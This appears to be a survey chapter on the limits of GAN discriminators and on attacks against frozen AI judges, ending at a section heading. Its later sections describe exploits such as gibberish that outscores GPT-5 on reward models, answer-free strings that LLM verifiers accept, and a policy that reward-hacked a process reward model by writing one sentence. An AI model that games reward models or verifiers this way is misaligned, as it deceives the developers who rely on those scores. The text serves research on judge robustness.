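Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that real training adjusts a network's parameters, not the probabilities directly, which creates other points where training can stop. They justified the method on the grounds that such networks perform well in practice. The proof also assumes that the discriminator can represent any function and that averages over the data are exact, which would take unlimited examples.

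### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a GAN achieves when its discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, n. They defined the *neural net distance* between two distributions μ and ν as the largest difference in average score that any such discriminator can produce:

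$$d(\mu,\nu) = \max_{D}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\right|$$

If the distance is 0.02, no discriminator of that size scores real images more than 0.02 higher, on average, than generated ones.

Suppose we draw m images at random from the true distribution and build a generator that produces only those m images. Arora and colleagues proved that this generator is almost certainly within distance ε of the data once m exceeds a constant times

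$$\frac{n\log(n/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The logarithm also contains a term for how sensitive the discriminator's output is to its parameters.

The proof depends on the number of different discriminators being limited. A standard bound applies to any one discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, chosen before we draw the m images. The probability that its average score on those images differs from its average over the whole distribution by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). If each of the n parameters is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2³²ⁿ discriminators. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is then at most 2³²ⁿ times that bound, which becomes tiny once m is somewhat above 11n/ε². For parameters that can take any value, Arora and colleagues covered the range with a fine grid, so that every discriminator is nearly identical to one on the grid.

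With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, 11n/ε² is about 1.1 billion images. That is far more than most image collections contain, but small compared with the variety of real faces. Forty independent yes-or-no features, such as glasses or a beard, already allow 1.1 trillion combinations. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, while the number of images needed grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters.

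More training examples don't help, because the result already compares the m images with the true distribution, which amounts to unlimited real data. The m images also need not come from the training set, so a search for copied training images might find none. Each image is realistic, so no single output is an exploit. The defect is that the distribution as a whole lacks most of the variety the designers want. A discriminator that compares images within a batch could detect repeats, but if the generator has 1.1 billion equally likely images, a batch needs about 39,000 of them to have an even chance of containing a repeat.

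The same counting argument also shows that if the number of training examples exceeds a similar threshold, the neural net distance measured on samples is close to the distance between the full distributions. So if no discriminator of this size can tell a generator's output from the training data, such discriminators will also find it hard to tell that output from new data. Arora and colleagues showed that stronger distances lack this property. In high dimensions, two samples of modest size from the same normal distribution are far apart in both Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance, so a perfect generator would look bad, and one that had memorised the training data would look perfect. They add that if human vision is comparable to a network of moderate size, a small neural net distance may be enough for images to look real to people.

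A designer thus seems to have to choose between strong discriminators, which overfit, and weak ones, which miss a lack of variety. Bai (2018) argued in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that discriminators only need to be good at detecting the failures of the particular family of generators in use. With such discriminators, a GAN can in principle learn the distribution in Wasserstein distance from a manageable number of examples.

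Even when the generator's size is limited, a larger discriminator probably won't always be enough to ensure that it learns the target distribution, according to *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022). The argument uses pseudorandom generators, algorithms from cryptography that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. An algorithm that stretches 100 bits to 1,000 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output is very far from uniform. If simple enough algorithms of this kind exist, as cryptographers widely assume, then for many target distributions there is a shallow generator network whose output is far from the target, but no discriminator of practical size and steepness can detect the difference. The result holds even with unlimited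 data, and even when another network could generate the target perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also built one such generator from a well-studied candidate algorithm, and a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to tell its output from uniform noise. But they built the generator by hand, and there is no evidence that gradient descent would find one like it. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that ordinary GANs fail in this way. It is compatible with Bai's result, which requires discriminators matched to the generators. Chen and colleagues note that such positive results scale poorly with the dimension of the data or need strong assumptions, such as a generator that can be run in reverse.

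More recent theory hasn't removed the limitation. According to *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026), the earliest convergence guarantees for GANs showed that the chosen set of discriminators can't distinguish the learned distribution from the data. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a stronger discriminator detects more but is harder to optimise and needs more samples.

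### The birthday-paradox test

The theorem shows that a generator with little variety *could* satisfy the discriminator. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested whether trained generators have so little variety. Searching hundreds of thousands of images for repeats by eye is impractical, so the test used the birthday paradox, which says that in a group of 23 people there is about an even chance that some two share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator has N equally likely images, a sample of roughly √N will probably contain a duplicate.

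They drew a sample, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If samples of size s often contained a near-duplicate pair, they estimated the number of distinct images at about s².

For a standard convolutional GAN (DCGAN) trained on celebrity faces, a sample of about 400 generated images had an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that the GAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, although its training set had more than 200,000 images. ALI, which trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed a sample of about 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures in ten categories, finding duplicates took 500 images of birds or ships but only 50 of cars or frogs. This suggests about 2,500 distinct images each for cars and frogs, compared with 6,000 per category in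 the dataset. The training images closest to the duplicates were clearly different from them, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This matches the theory, although Arora and Zhang call their experiment a crude first test. Metz and colleagues also found that their generators covered more kinds of image when the discriminator was larger.

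The estimates assume that all images are equally likely. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would show a duplicate in most samples of 20, though repeating one image that often would also be a failure. The method doesn't work on blurry images, and it was inconclusive for bedrooms, where the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images. About 5% of the generated bedrooms (43 of 900) had the same noise pattern, even though the discriminator had kept learning.

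The observed variety is also thousands of times lower than the billion or so images from the calculation above. A limited discriminator can therefore explain only part of this gap, and the rest probably comes from how the two networks train together. Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, found that designs like ALI have theoretical limitations of their own, even on realistic image distributions, so ALI's higher score doesn't show that an encoder solves the problem.

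### Games with no stable solution

In a GAN, a *pure equilibrium* is a pair of networks where neither can improve its own objective while the other stays the same. Rock, paper, scissors has no pure equilibrium, because either player can beat an opponent who always makes the same choice. It has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both players pick each option a third of the time. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) uses a classical theorem to show that a GAN has a mixed equilibrium if the parameters stay within closed, bounded ranges and the objective varies continuously with them. But ordinary training produces a single generator and a single discriminator, so each plays a pure strategy.

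Arora and colleagues built a GAN that behaves like rock, paper, scissors. The data are three equally common points on a circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The generator produces a single point, and the discriminator's score is a narrow bump that it can place anywhere. If the generator is at 0, the best discriminator puts its bump on one of the other two data points. The generator's best response is to move to the top of the bump, but the discriminator then moves the bump away, so the two never settle.

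That generator is too simple to copy the data, but a more capable one can get stuck in the same way, as the generator of A, B and C did when it moved on after each retraining. In a second example, the generator has three movable points and the discriminator three movable bumps. If all three points start at 0, the best discriminator puts at least two bumps at either 120 or 240 degrees, and all three points move there together. The generator could copy the data exactly at any step, but a sequence of best responses never gets it there.

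The same paper proves that an approximate equilibrium exists if we allow a mixture of about n log(n/ε)/ε² generators, or one larger network that combines them. But such an equilibrium doesn't require the mixture to match the variety of the data. In the proof, each generator only has to produce something close to a single real image, so the whole mixture can be another short list of images like the one in the capacity result.

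Arora and colleagues also trained a mixture of five generators with five discriminators. It scored 7.72 on Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, compared with 7.34 for a single pair of networks five times as large. Real images scored 11.24. In the birthday-paradox test, however, a mixture of three produced duplicates in samples of about 400 faces, as the ordinary DCGAN did.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that a GAN can also lack an equilibrium when the generator cannot match the data. Suppose the data are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, but the generator's design limits its standard deviation to 1. If the generator is also centred on 0, it produces too many central values and too few extreme ones. The optimal discriminator therefore gives 0 a score of 0.33 and 3 a score of 0.94. The generator can then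 raise its score by moving all its outputs to around 3, although they then match the data less well. However, some types of GAN do have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether real GANs end training at an equilibrium, where the generator cannot improve its objective against a fixed discriminator. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the objective improved quickly while the images completely lost their quality, which showed that the good images had depended on a discriminator that kept changing.

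Their remedy replaces the current discriminator in the generator's objective with the best one nearby:

$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D) - \|\tilde D - D\|^2$$

In this modified game, the generator trains against a discriminator that can respond within limits, much like the unrolled discriminator of Metz and colleagues. The best generator in a Wasserstein GAN, a variant described below, is provably always part of an equilibrium of this game.

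In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues measure how far a generator and discriminator are from equilibrium. Their *duality gap* is the value that the best possible discriminator would reach against the current generator, minus the value that the best possible generator would reach against the current discriminator. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In experiments on simple clusters, the gap fell to zero when training converged, and it stayed high or oscillated when the generator kept switching between clusters. When a digit generator settled permanently on one digit, the gap was steady but above zero. The gap is therefore a useful warning sign, but estimating it requires training a network to approximate the best discriminator, and that network also has limited capacity, so it could miss the same lack of variety.

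### Chasing, and over-exploiting a discriminator that lags behind

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, gradient steps may circle around it. Let the data always be 0, let the generator always produce the number θ, and let the discriminator give x the score φx. The difference between the average real and generated scores is −φθ, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower. Their directions of change are

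$$\dot\theta = \phi, \qquad \dot\phi = -\theta$$

From θ = 1 and φ = 0, the discriminator starts giving lower numbers higher scores, and the generator moves down towards 0. When the generator reaches the data at 0, φ is −1, so it continues to −1 before turning back. With infinitely small steps, the pair (θ, φ) circles the equilibrium (0, 0) forever. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair's distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles about every 140 steps.

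In a real network, one set of parameters produces every output, so an update meant to change one image also changes the others. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Durr, Mroueh and colleagues, 2022) isolated this effect by replacing the generator with a cloud of points. Each point followed partly the slope of the discriminator's score at its own position and partly the average slope over the whole cloud. The data were eight clusters in a circle. With no weight on the average, the cloud split up and covered all eight. When each point responded one fifth as strongly to the slope at any other point as to its own, the cloud stayed together and moved from cluster to cluster indefinitely.

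The discriminator can split the cloud only if its lowest score is very close to the cloud's centre, so that the slopes on opposite sides cancel out. If the lowest score is off-centre, the average slope moves the whole cloud away. The number of steps needed to reach that precision rises steeply with the coupling, so Durr and colleagues could stop the chase by giving the discriminator more steps for each generator step. A penalty on the gradients that the generator receives also worked, but only at intermediate strengths. If the penalty was too weak, the cloud kept switching between clusters, and if it was too strong, the cloud moved too slowly.

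The explanation is plausible for wide networks, which the model approximates, but the experiments are in two dimensions. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) similarly traces the instability of GANs to how the discriminator couples all the generator's outputs. It explains how a preference for a few kinds of output can spread, but not how mode collapse begins.

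The ideal guarantee requires an optimal discriminator at every step, an assumption that is "essentially never true in practice" according to Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*. When D is not optimal, the generator's gradient partly reflects D's current mistakes, and following it may raise the score without bringing the generator closer to the data. Giving D more steps reduces the problem but takes more computation. Munk and colleagues instead changed the generator's loss, adding a penalty called AdvAs, short for Adversary's Assistant:

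$$L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda\,\|\nabla_\phi L_{\text{adv}}\|^2$$

Here φ stands for all of the discriminator's parameters and L_adv is its loss. A large gradient means the discriminator could still improve a lot, so the penalty steers the generator away from outputs the discriminator has not yet adapted to. Under normal conditions, the penalty has no effect on the generator once the discriminator is optimal. In the one-number example, the penalty is λθ², which changes the generator's motion to φ − 2λθ. The pair now spirals in to the equilibrium.

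Munk and colleagues measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using the features of a separate image classifier. Lower is better. The generator does not train on FID, so it serves as an imperfect hidden measure. On handwritten digits, a GAN with the penalty and one discriminator step per generator step reached a best FID 28% better than the usual version with five steps. On small colour pictures, two steps with the penalty did about as well as five without it (14.5 and 15.0, within the variation between runs). On faces, the penalty lowered the final FID of StyleGAN2, a leading image generator at the time, by 7.5%. Early tests on two other kinds of GAN showed no clear benefit. The gains suggest that exploiting a lagging discriminator makes the generated images worse, though the penalty may also help by damping oscillations.

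### When the discriminator is too good

Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step can, in practice, stop the generator from learning at all, even though this is the obvious remedy for a lagging discriminator and the ideal guarantee requires it. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

A 64 by 64 colour image is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, one for each pixel value, but a generator that starts from 100 random numbers can only reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions within that space. Real images probably also lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. Two such surfaces may cross, but they almost never overlap any further, like two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper. A discriminator can then output 1 on nearly all the real images and 0 on nearly all the generated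 ones. Its score is flat around each image, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a discriminator and its slope are within ε of the perfect discriminator and its slope, the gradient of the original generator loss, log(1 − D), is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its parameters. At ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.01M. They also trained a DCGAN for up to 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy approached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even though the generated images looked remarkably good.

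This result makes the birthday-paradox test harder to interpret. If a new discriminator can separate a DCGAN's images from real ones almost perfectly, the DCGAN has not reached the state described in Arora and colleagues' theorem, where no discriminator of that size can tell them apart. Its lack of variety must then come at least partly from training. A discriminator can also detect traces that people would not notice and still give no useful signal about which kinds of image are missing.

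The alternative loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, log D, keeps the gradient from vanishing, but *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that it contributes to unstable, oscillating training. Arjovsky and Bottou's first proposal was to add random noise to both real and generated images. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains that this makes the two distributions overlap, so their density ratio is defined everywhere. However, Arora and colleagues proved that if the noise is small, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays near its maximum with finite samples in high dimensions.

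### Limiting how steep the discriminator can be

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. In the paper's example, the data lie on a vertical line and the generator produces an identical line at a distance θ to the side. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't show whether the generator is getting closer. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it falls steadily as the generator's line approaches the data.

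An equivalent formula makes this usable for training:

$$W(p,q) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is over 1-Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds 1. The network f, called a critic, outputs a score of any size instead of a probability. The slope limit prevents this score from jumping between a high flat region and a low one. For the parallel lines, the best critic's score changes steadily from one line to the other, so its gradient points the generator towards the data at any distance. Training the critic further therefore makes its gradient more reliable instead of making it vanish. The slope limit also restricts exploits, because a small change to an image can only raise its score by a small amount.

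The original method enforced the limit on the critic's slope by clipping every parameter of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, and it trained the critic for five steps per generator step. Arjovsky and colleagues called their own clipping "clearly terrible". A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can make gradients vanish again. The usual replacement is a penalty on the critic's slope along lines between real and generated examples, as described in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019).

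Arjovsky and colleagues also claimed that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse is the best response to a fixed discriminator. They are right about collapse against a fixed discriminator, but the general claim seems too strong. A real critic is a network of limited size, so training minimises a neural net distance instead of the true Wasserstein distance, and a generator that produces only Arora and colleagues' short list of images can still make that distance small. Chen and colleagues' result also applies to critics with limited slopes. Two of the three GAN types whose images deteriorated in Farnia and Ozdaglar's test were Wasserstein GANs, one with clipping and one with the slope penalty.

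The slope limit also has a drawback in theory. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) bounds a GAN's error using both the capacity of the discriminator and its steepness. In that analysis, a large enough generator adds no error of its own, but only if all the discriminators share a limit on steepness, so the discriminator must approximate the ideal one closely without becoming too steep. The analysis also assumes exact minimisation on the training sample, which alternating gradient steps do not guarantee. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these steps can still cycle or stop at points that are not equilibria.

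## Deliberate attacks on frozen judges

A frozen judge's scores for unfamiliar inputs are extrapolations, and researchers can find out how wrong they get by deliberately searching for exploits.

### From image classifiers to judges

The first targets were image classifiers. By 2013 researchers had found adversarial examples, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) that an attack doesn't have to start from a real image. They used an evolutionary process, repeatedly keeping and varying the images that a classifier scored highest, and ended up with static and abstract patterns that it labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. These "fooling images" fit the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the classifier had learned to tell one kind of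 photograph from another and had never trained on static.

In the comment *On “Conditions for Goodhart's curse”*, Sören Mind (2017) argued that when a system manipulates its input to maximise a network's estimate of some feature, this is the standard problem of adversarial examples. Mind added that picking the best of many candidates is a kind of evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. Several recent attacks on judges also work without a gradient.

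### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a reward model using only its scores. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. A second language model, the attack policy, writes an answer in ordinary language. A fixed substitution then swaps the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) for others, turning it into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the substitution never changes, the attack policy learns which words turn into high-scoring nonsense.

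The attack policy was trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. The experiments used two substitutions. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other decodes one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. The experiments also included attacks on a second reward model, based on Qwen.

| Text | Mean score, Llama judge | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen judge | Share above GPT-5's answer |
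|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Attack with mismatched vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |

Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15 on the Llama judge and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. After training, a typical reply to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog was a string of programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the judge's average scores for the gibberish and for GPT-5's answers imply that people would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

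The judge gave random tokens low scores, so it doesn't simply reward unfamiliar text. But the search here found text that scored 47 points higher than random tokens, which shows how little random samples reveal about what a search can find. Kwa and colleagues' tests on random text are therefore less reassuring.

The exploit depends on response length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatched-vocabulary responses, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length tested up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 at the full 2,048. The attack optimised only the scores of complete responses, so there was no reason to expect truncated ones to score well.

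The attack used no KL penalty. A penalty would probably rule out this exploit in ordinary training, though not all developers use one. Suppose a reference model gave each of 2,048 nonsense tokens a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always produced that text would have a KL distance of about 14,100 from the reference model, so a gain of 26 points would outweigh the penalty only if its coefficient β were below about 0.002.

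### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution, which should make it harder for a wrong solution to get a high score. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on mathematics. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the probability of success after each step, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is trained to locate the first error, and the score for the whole solution is its lowest step score.

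The lowest level of pressure involves no optimisation. Tiwari and colleagues made changes to existing solutions or their questions and recorded the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
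| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges rightly ignored changes of wording, but they were inconsistent about errors. The Qwen judge scored some solutions with invented assumptions near zero and barely changed its scores for others. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises a swapped question while Qwen mostly misses it, but the averages in their table don't fit this, so the comparison is unclear. They conclude that these judges detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen judge, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched.

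The second level uses gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens that raises the judge's score when added to each of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. The same sequence was then added to eight flawed solutions to problems from the following year. For the small Skywork judge, 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the first set and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the second. The sequences consisted mostly of mathematical connecting words and formatting. Against the 7-billion-parameter Skywork judge, the best result on the first set was 0.35, up from 0.29. The attack failed against the Qwen judge, with the score on the first set falling from 0.66 to 0.44. Eight solutions per set is a small sample, but the effect on the small Skywork judge is too large to be noise.

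At the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, with a process reward model as the only reward. They used the small Skywork judge in one run and the Qwen judge in another, and compared the judge's score with accuracy, the share of final answers that were correct. With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

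The Qwen judge resisted the gradient search but failed under ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because the gradient search could only add text to a flawed solution. The flawed step remained and limited the score, since a solution is scored by its worst step. The policy trained with reinforcement learning could omit the solution entirely, which left no mathematical errors for the judge to penalize. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a judge is robust, because another attack may have options that the first one lacked.

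The Skywork policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy scored 0.25, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since training had barely changed accuracy. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. This probably made exploits the easiest way to raise the score.

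### Near-empty answers that verifiers accept

The simplest attacks give the judge a fixed string and record whether the judge accepts it. They suit *verifiers*, which compare an answer with a reference solution and decide whether the two match. The comparison should be easy because the correct answer is in the prompt.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave LLM judges ten strings that contain no answer, such as a blank space, a colon or the word "Solution". They began the project after one of their own training runs collapsed into such phrases. Averaged over all ten strings and five sets of mathematical and general questions, the false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rates for particular strings and sets were sometimes much higher. Claude accepted a blank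 space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set, although its instructions were to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Normal answers nearly always contain an attempt at the problem, so these tests don't include the inputs on which the judge fails.

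Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote of five attempts had mixed results. The strings' average success rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% against Qwen2.5-72B, but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% against the 7-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues also searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences for ones similar to the strings that worked. Several of these also fooled GPT-4o, one of them on half of a set of school arithmetic problems, so blocking a list of known strings would leave many similar ones.

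Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 types of pattern on 471 mathematics problems, including single symbols, random characters and bare claims that the answer is correct. The patterns' average success rate ranged from 0.1% to 23.7%, depending on the verifier. When they fine-tuned a small verifier to judge more accurately, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the patterns' success rate against it also rose, from 12.3% to 18.8%.

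The most resistant verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attack more text to influence, and that training on a plain right-or-wrong decision teaches a verifier to ignore surface features. The lack of written reasoning can't fully explain xVerify's resistance, because the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also gave only verdicts, and many of them failed badly. xVerify's training probably matters at least as much.

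The average false-positive rate for a type of pattern can also mislead. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited individual strings on the same 471 problems and found that a string's rate could differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points. The worst string matters most because training can concentrate on it.

### What the attacker can see

The attacks differ in how much information they need from the judge. Fixed strings can be written without knowing anything about it, and a tester needs only its accept-or-reject verdicts to see which ones work. A search guided by the judge's scores can also exploit small differences between answers that a verdict would hide.

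Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, used each judge's scores to find its stylistic preferences. Their program starts from a good answer, applies one of eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as a change of tone or length, and uses the change in score to choose the next edit, with a limit of 25 interactions. The edits are meant to preserve the content, but they raised scores by an average of one to two points on a nine-point scale, and more than 65% of attacks succeeded. Any increase over the original score counted as a success, so if the judge's scores are at all noisy, the best of 25 attempts will usually beat the first even when style has no effect. This effect, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, probably explains some of the successes, but it is less likely to explain an average gain of one or two points.

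With an open judge, the attacker can also use gradients. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) raised a judge's ratings of images' quality or safety by making changes that people can't see. Their attacker doesn't know the judge's prompt, so the search makes the image more likely to get a "yes" to simple questions about what it shows, and moves the judge's internal representation of it towards those of images that score highly.

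| Attack | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed strings | None to choose the strings; verdicts to test them | 6% to 81% accepted by general-purpose models from 7 billion parameters up |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed patterns | None to choose the patterns; verdicts to test them | 0.1% to 24% accepted |
| Yang and colleagues, style edits | Scores, 25 interactions | One to two points gained out of nine |
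| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Scores, 512 per training step | 93% to 100% above GPT-5's answers |
| Tiwari and colleagues, added tokens | Gradients | 0.24 to 0.95 on one judge, little or no gain on two |
| Tiwari and colleagues, trained policy | Scores | Over 0.8 and 1.0, with accuracy of 4% or less |
| Wang and colleagues, altered images | Gradients of an open judge | Higher quality and safety ratings |

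Gradients make the search for an attack more efficient, but the table gives little evidence that hiding a judge's weights protects it. The gibberish attack needed only the judge's scores, and so did the policy that defeated the Qwen process reward model after a gradient search had failed. Any developer who trains a policy against a judge gives the training algorithm the same access to scores, usually with many more queries than an outside attacker could make.

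### Do larger judges resist better?

The two studies of fixed strings seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers 66.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues found that the attack success rate against the same family mostly fell with size, from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.7% at 7 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion.

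The prompt may explain most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues included the question in their standard prompt, while Huang and colleagues left it out when they measured the accuracy of untrained verifiers, and probably did the same for the attacks. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference, and overlook the answer they were supposed to check. A small model can't solve the problem as often. This fits the mathematics results well, but the rate on open-ended reasoning questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also be involved.

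Size helped against the gradient search, which barely affected the larger Skywork judge, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't train a policy against that judge. Specialisation can matter more than size. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of the patterns, ten times the rate of the general model of the same size. The most resistant verifier was the smallest, a half-billion-parameter version of xVerify.

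Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues also tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepted essentially only one of 14 strings. Newer models may resist most of the known strings, but this is only one model, and the result doesn't show how it would do against a search that targeted it. The gibberish attack succeeded even against a reward model that led its benchmark.

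### Do exploits transfer between judges?

If an exploit works on several judges, an attacker can develop it on an open model and use it on a closed one, and a developer gains less from averaging several judges. The evidence that exploits transfer is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) studied instructions hidden in the text that a judge grades and found that 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks transferred between open models. Zhao and colleagues' strings worked on models from several companies, although at very different rates. For attacks that use style, however, Yang and colleagues found that each judge had its own set of weaknesses, and an attack learned on one did not readily work on another.

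A plausible explanation is that judges share some weaknesses because they learned from similar text and were all trained to follow instructions, while their preferences in tone or layout depend more on the details of each model's training. The process reward models partly fit this explanation. The Skywork judge rewarded elaborate wrong solutions and the Qwen judge rewarded saying nothing, so each exploit might well fail on the other judge. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining judges with different weaknesses for this reason, but they only tested whether exploits transfer to new problems, not to new judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attack policy for each target, so their results show that gibberish can fool both reward models, but not that the same gibberish fools both.

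### Why a successful attack doesn't predict training

A successful attack proves that an exploit exists and that some search can find it. Ordinary training searches only the answers the policy samples, and the policy starts out writing sensible ones. The gibberish attack got around this limit by translating sensible answers into nonsense before the judge saw them. A normal policy would almost never produce such text by itself.

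Even the simple strings are rare. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from a small language model before any reinforcement learning, and only 19 matched any of the 14 exploit types they looked for. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one exploit every 36 steps, and the judge would still have to accept it. In their control runs from ordinary starting policies, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

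Similarly, one of the untrained verifiers tested by Huang and colleagues accepted single symbols as answers 23.6% of the time under attack, but a policy trained against it did not learn to exploit this. They suspect the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger policy or a longer run might still find it.

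## Training runs against a fixed judge, checked by a hidden measure

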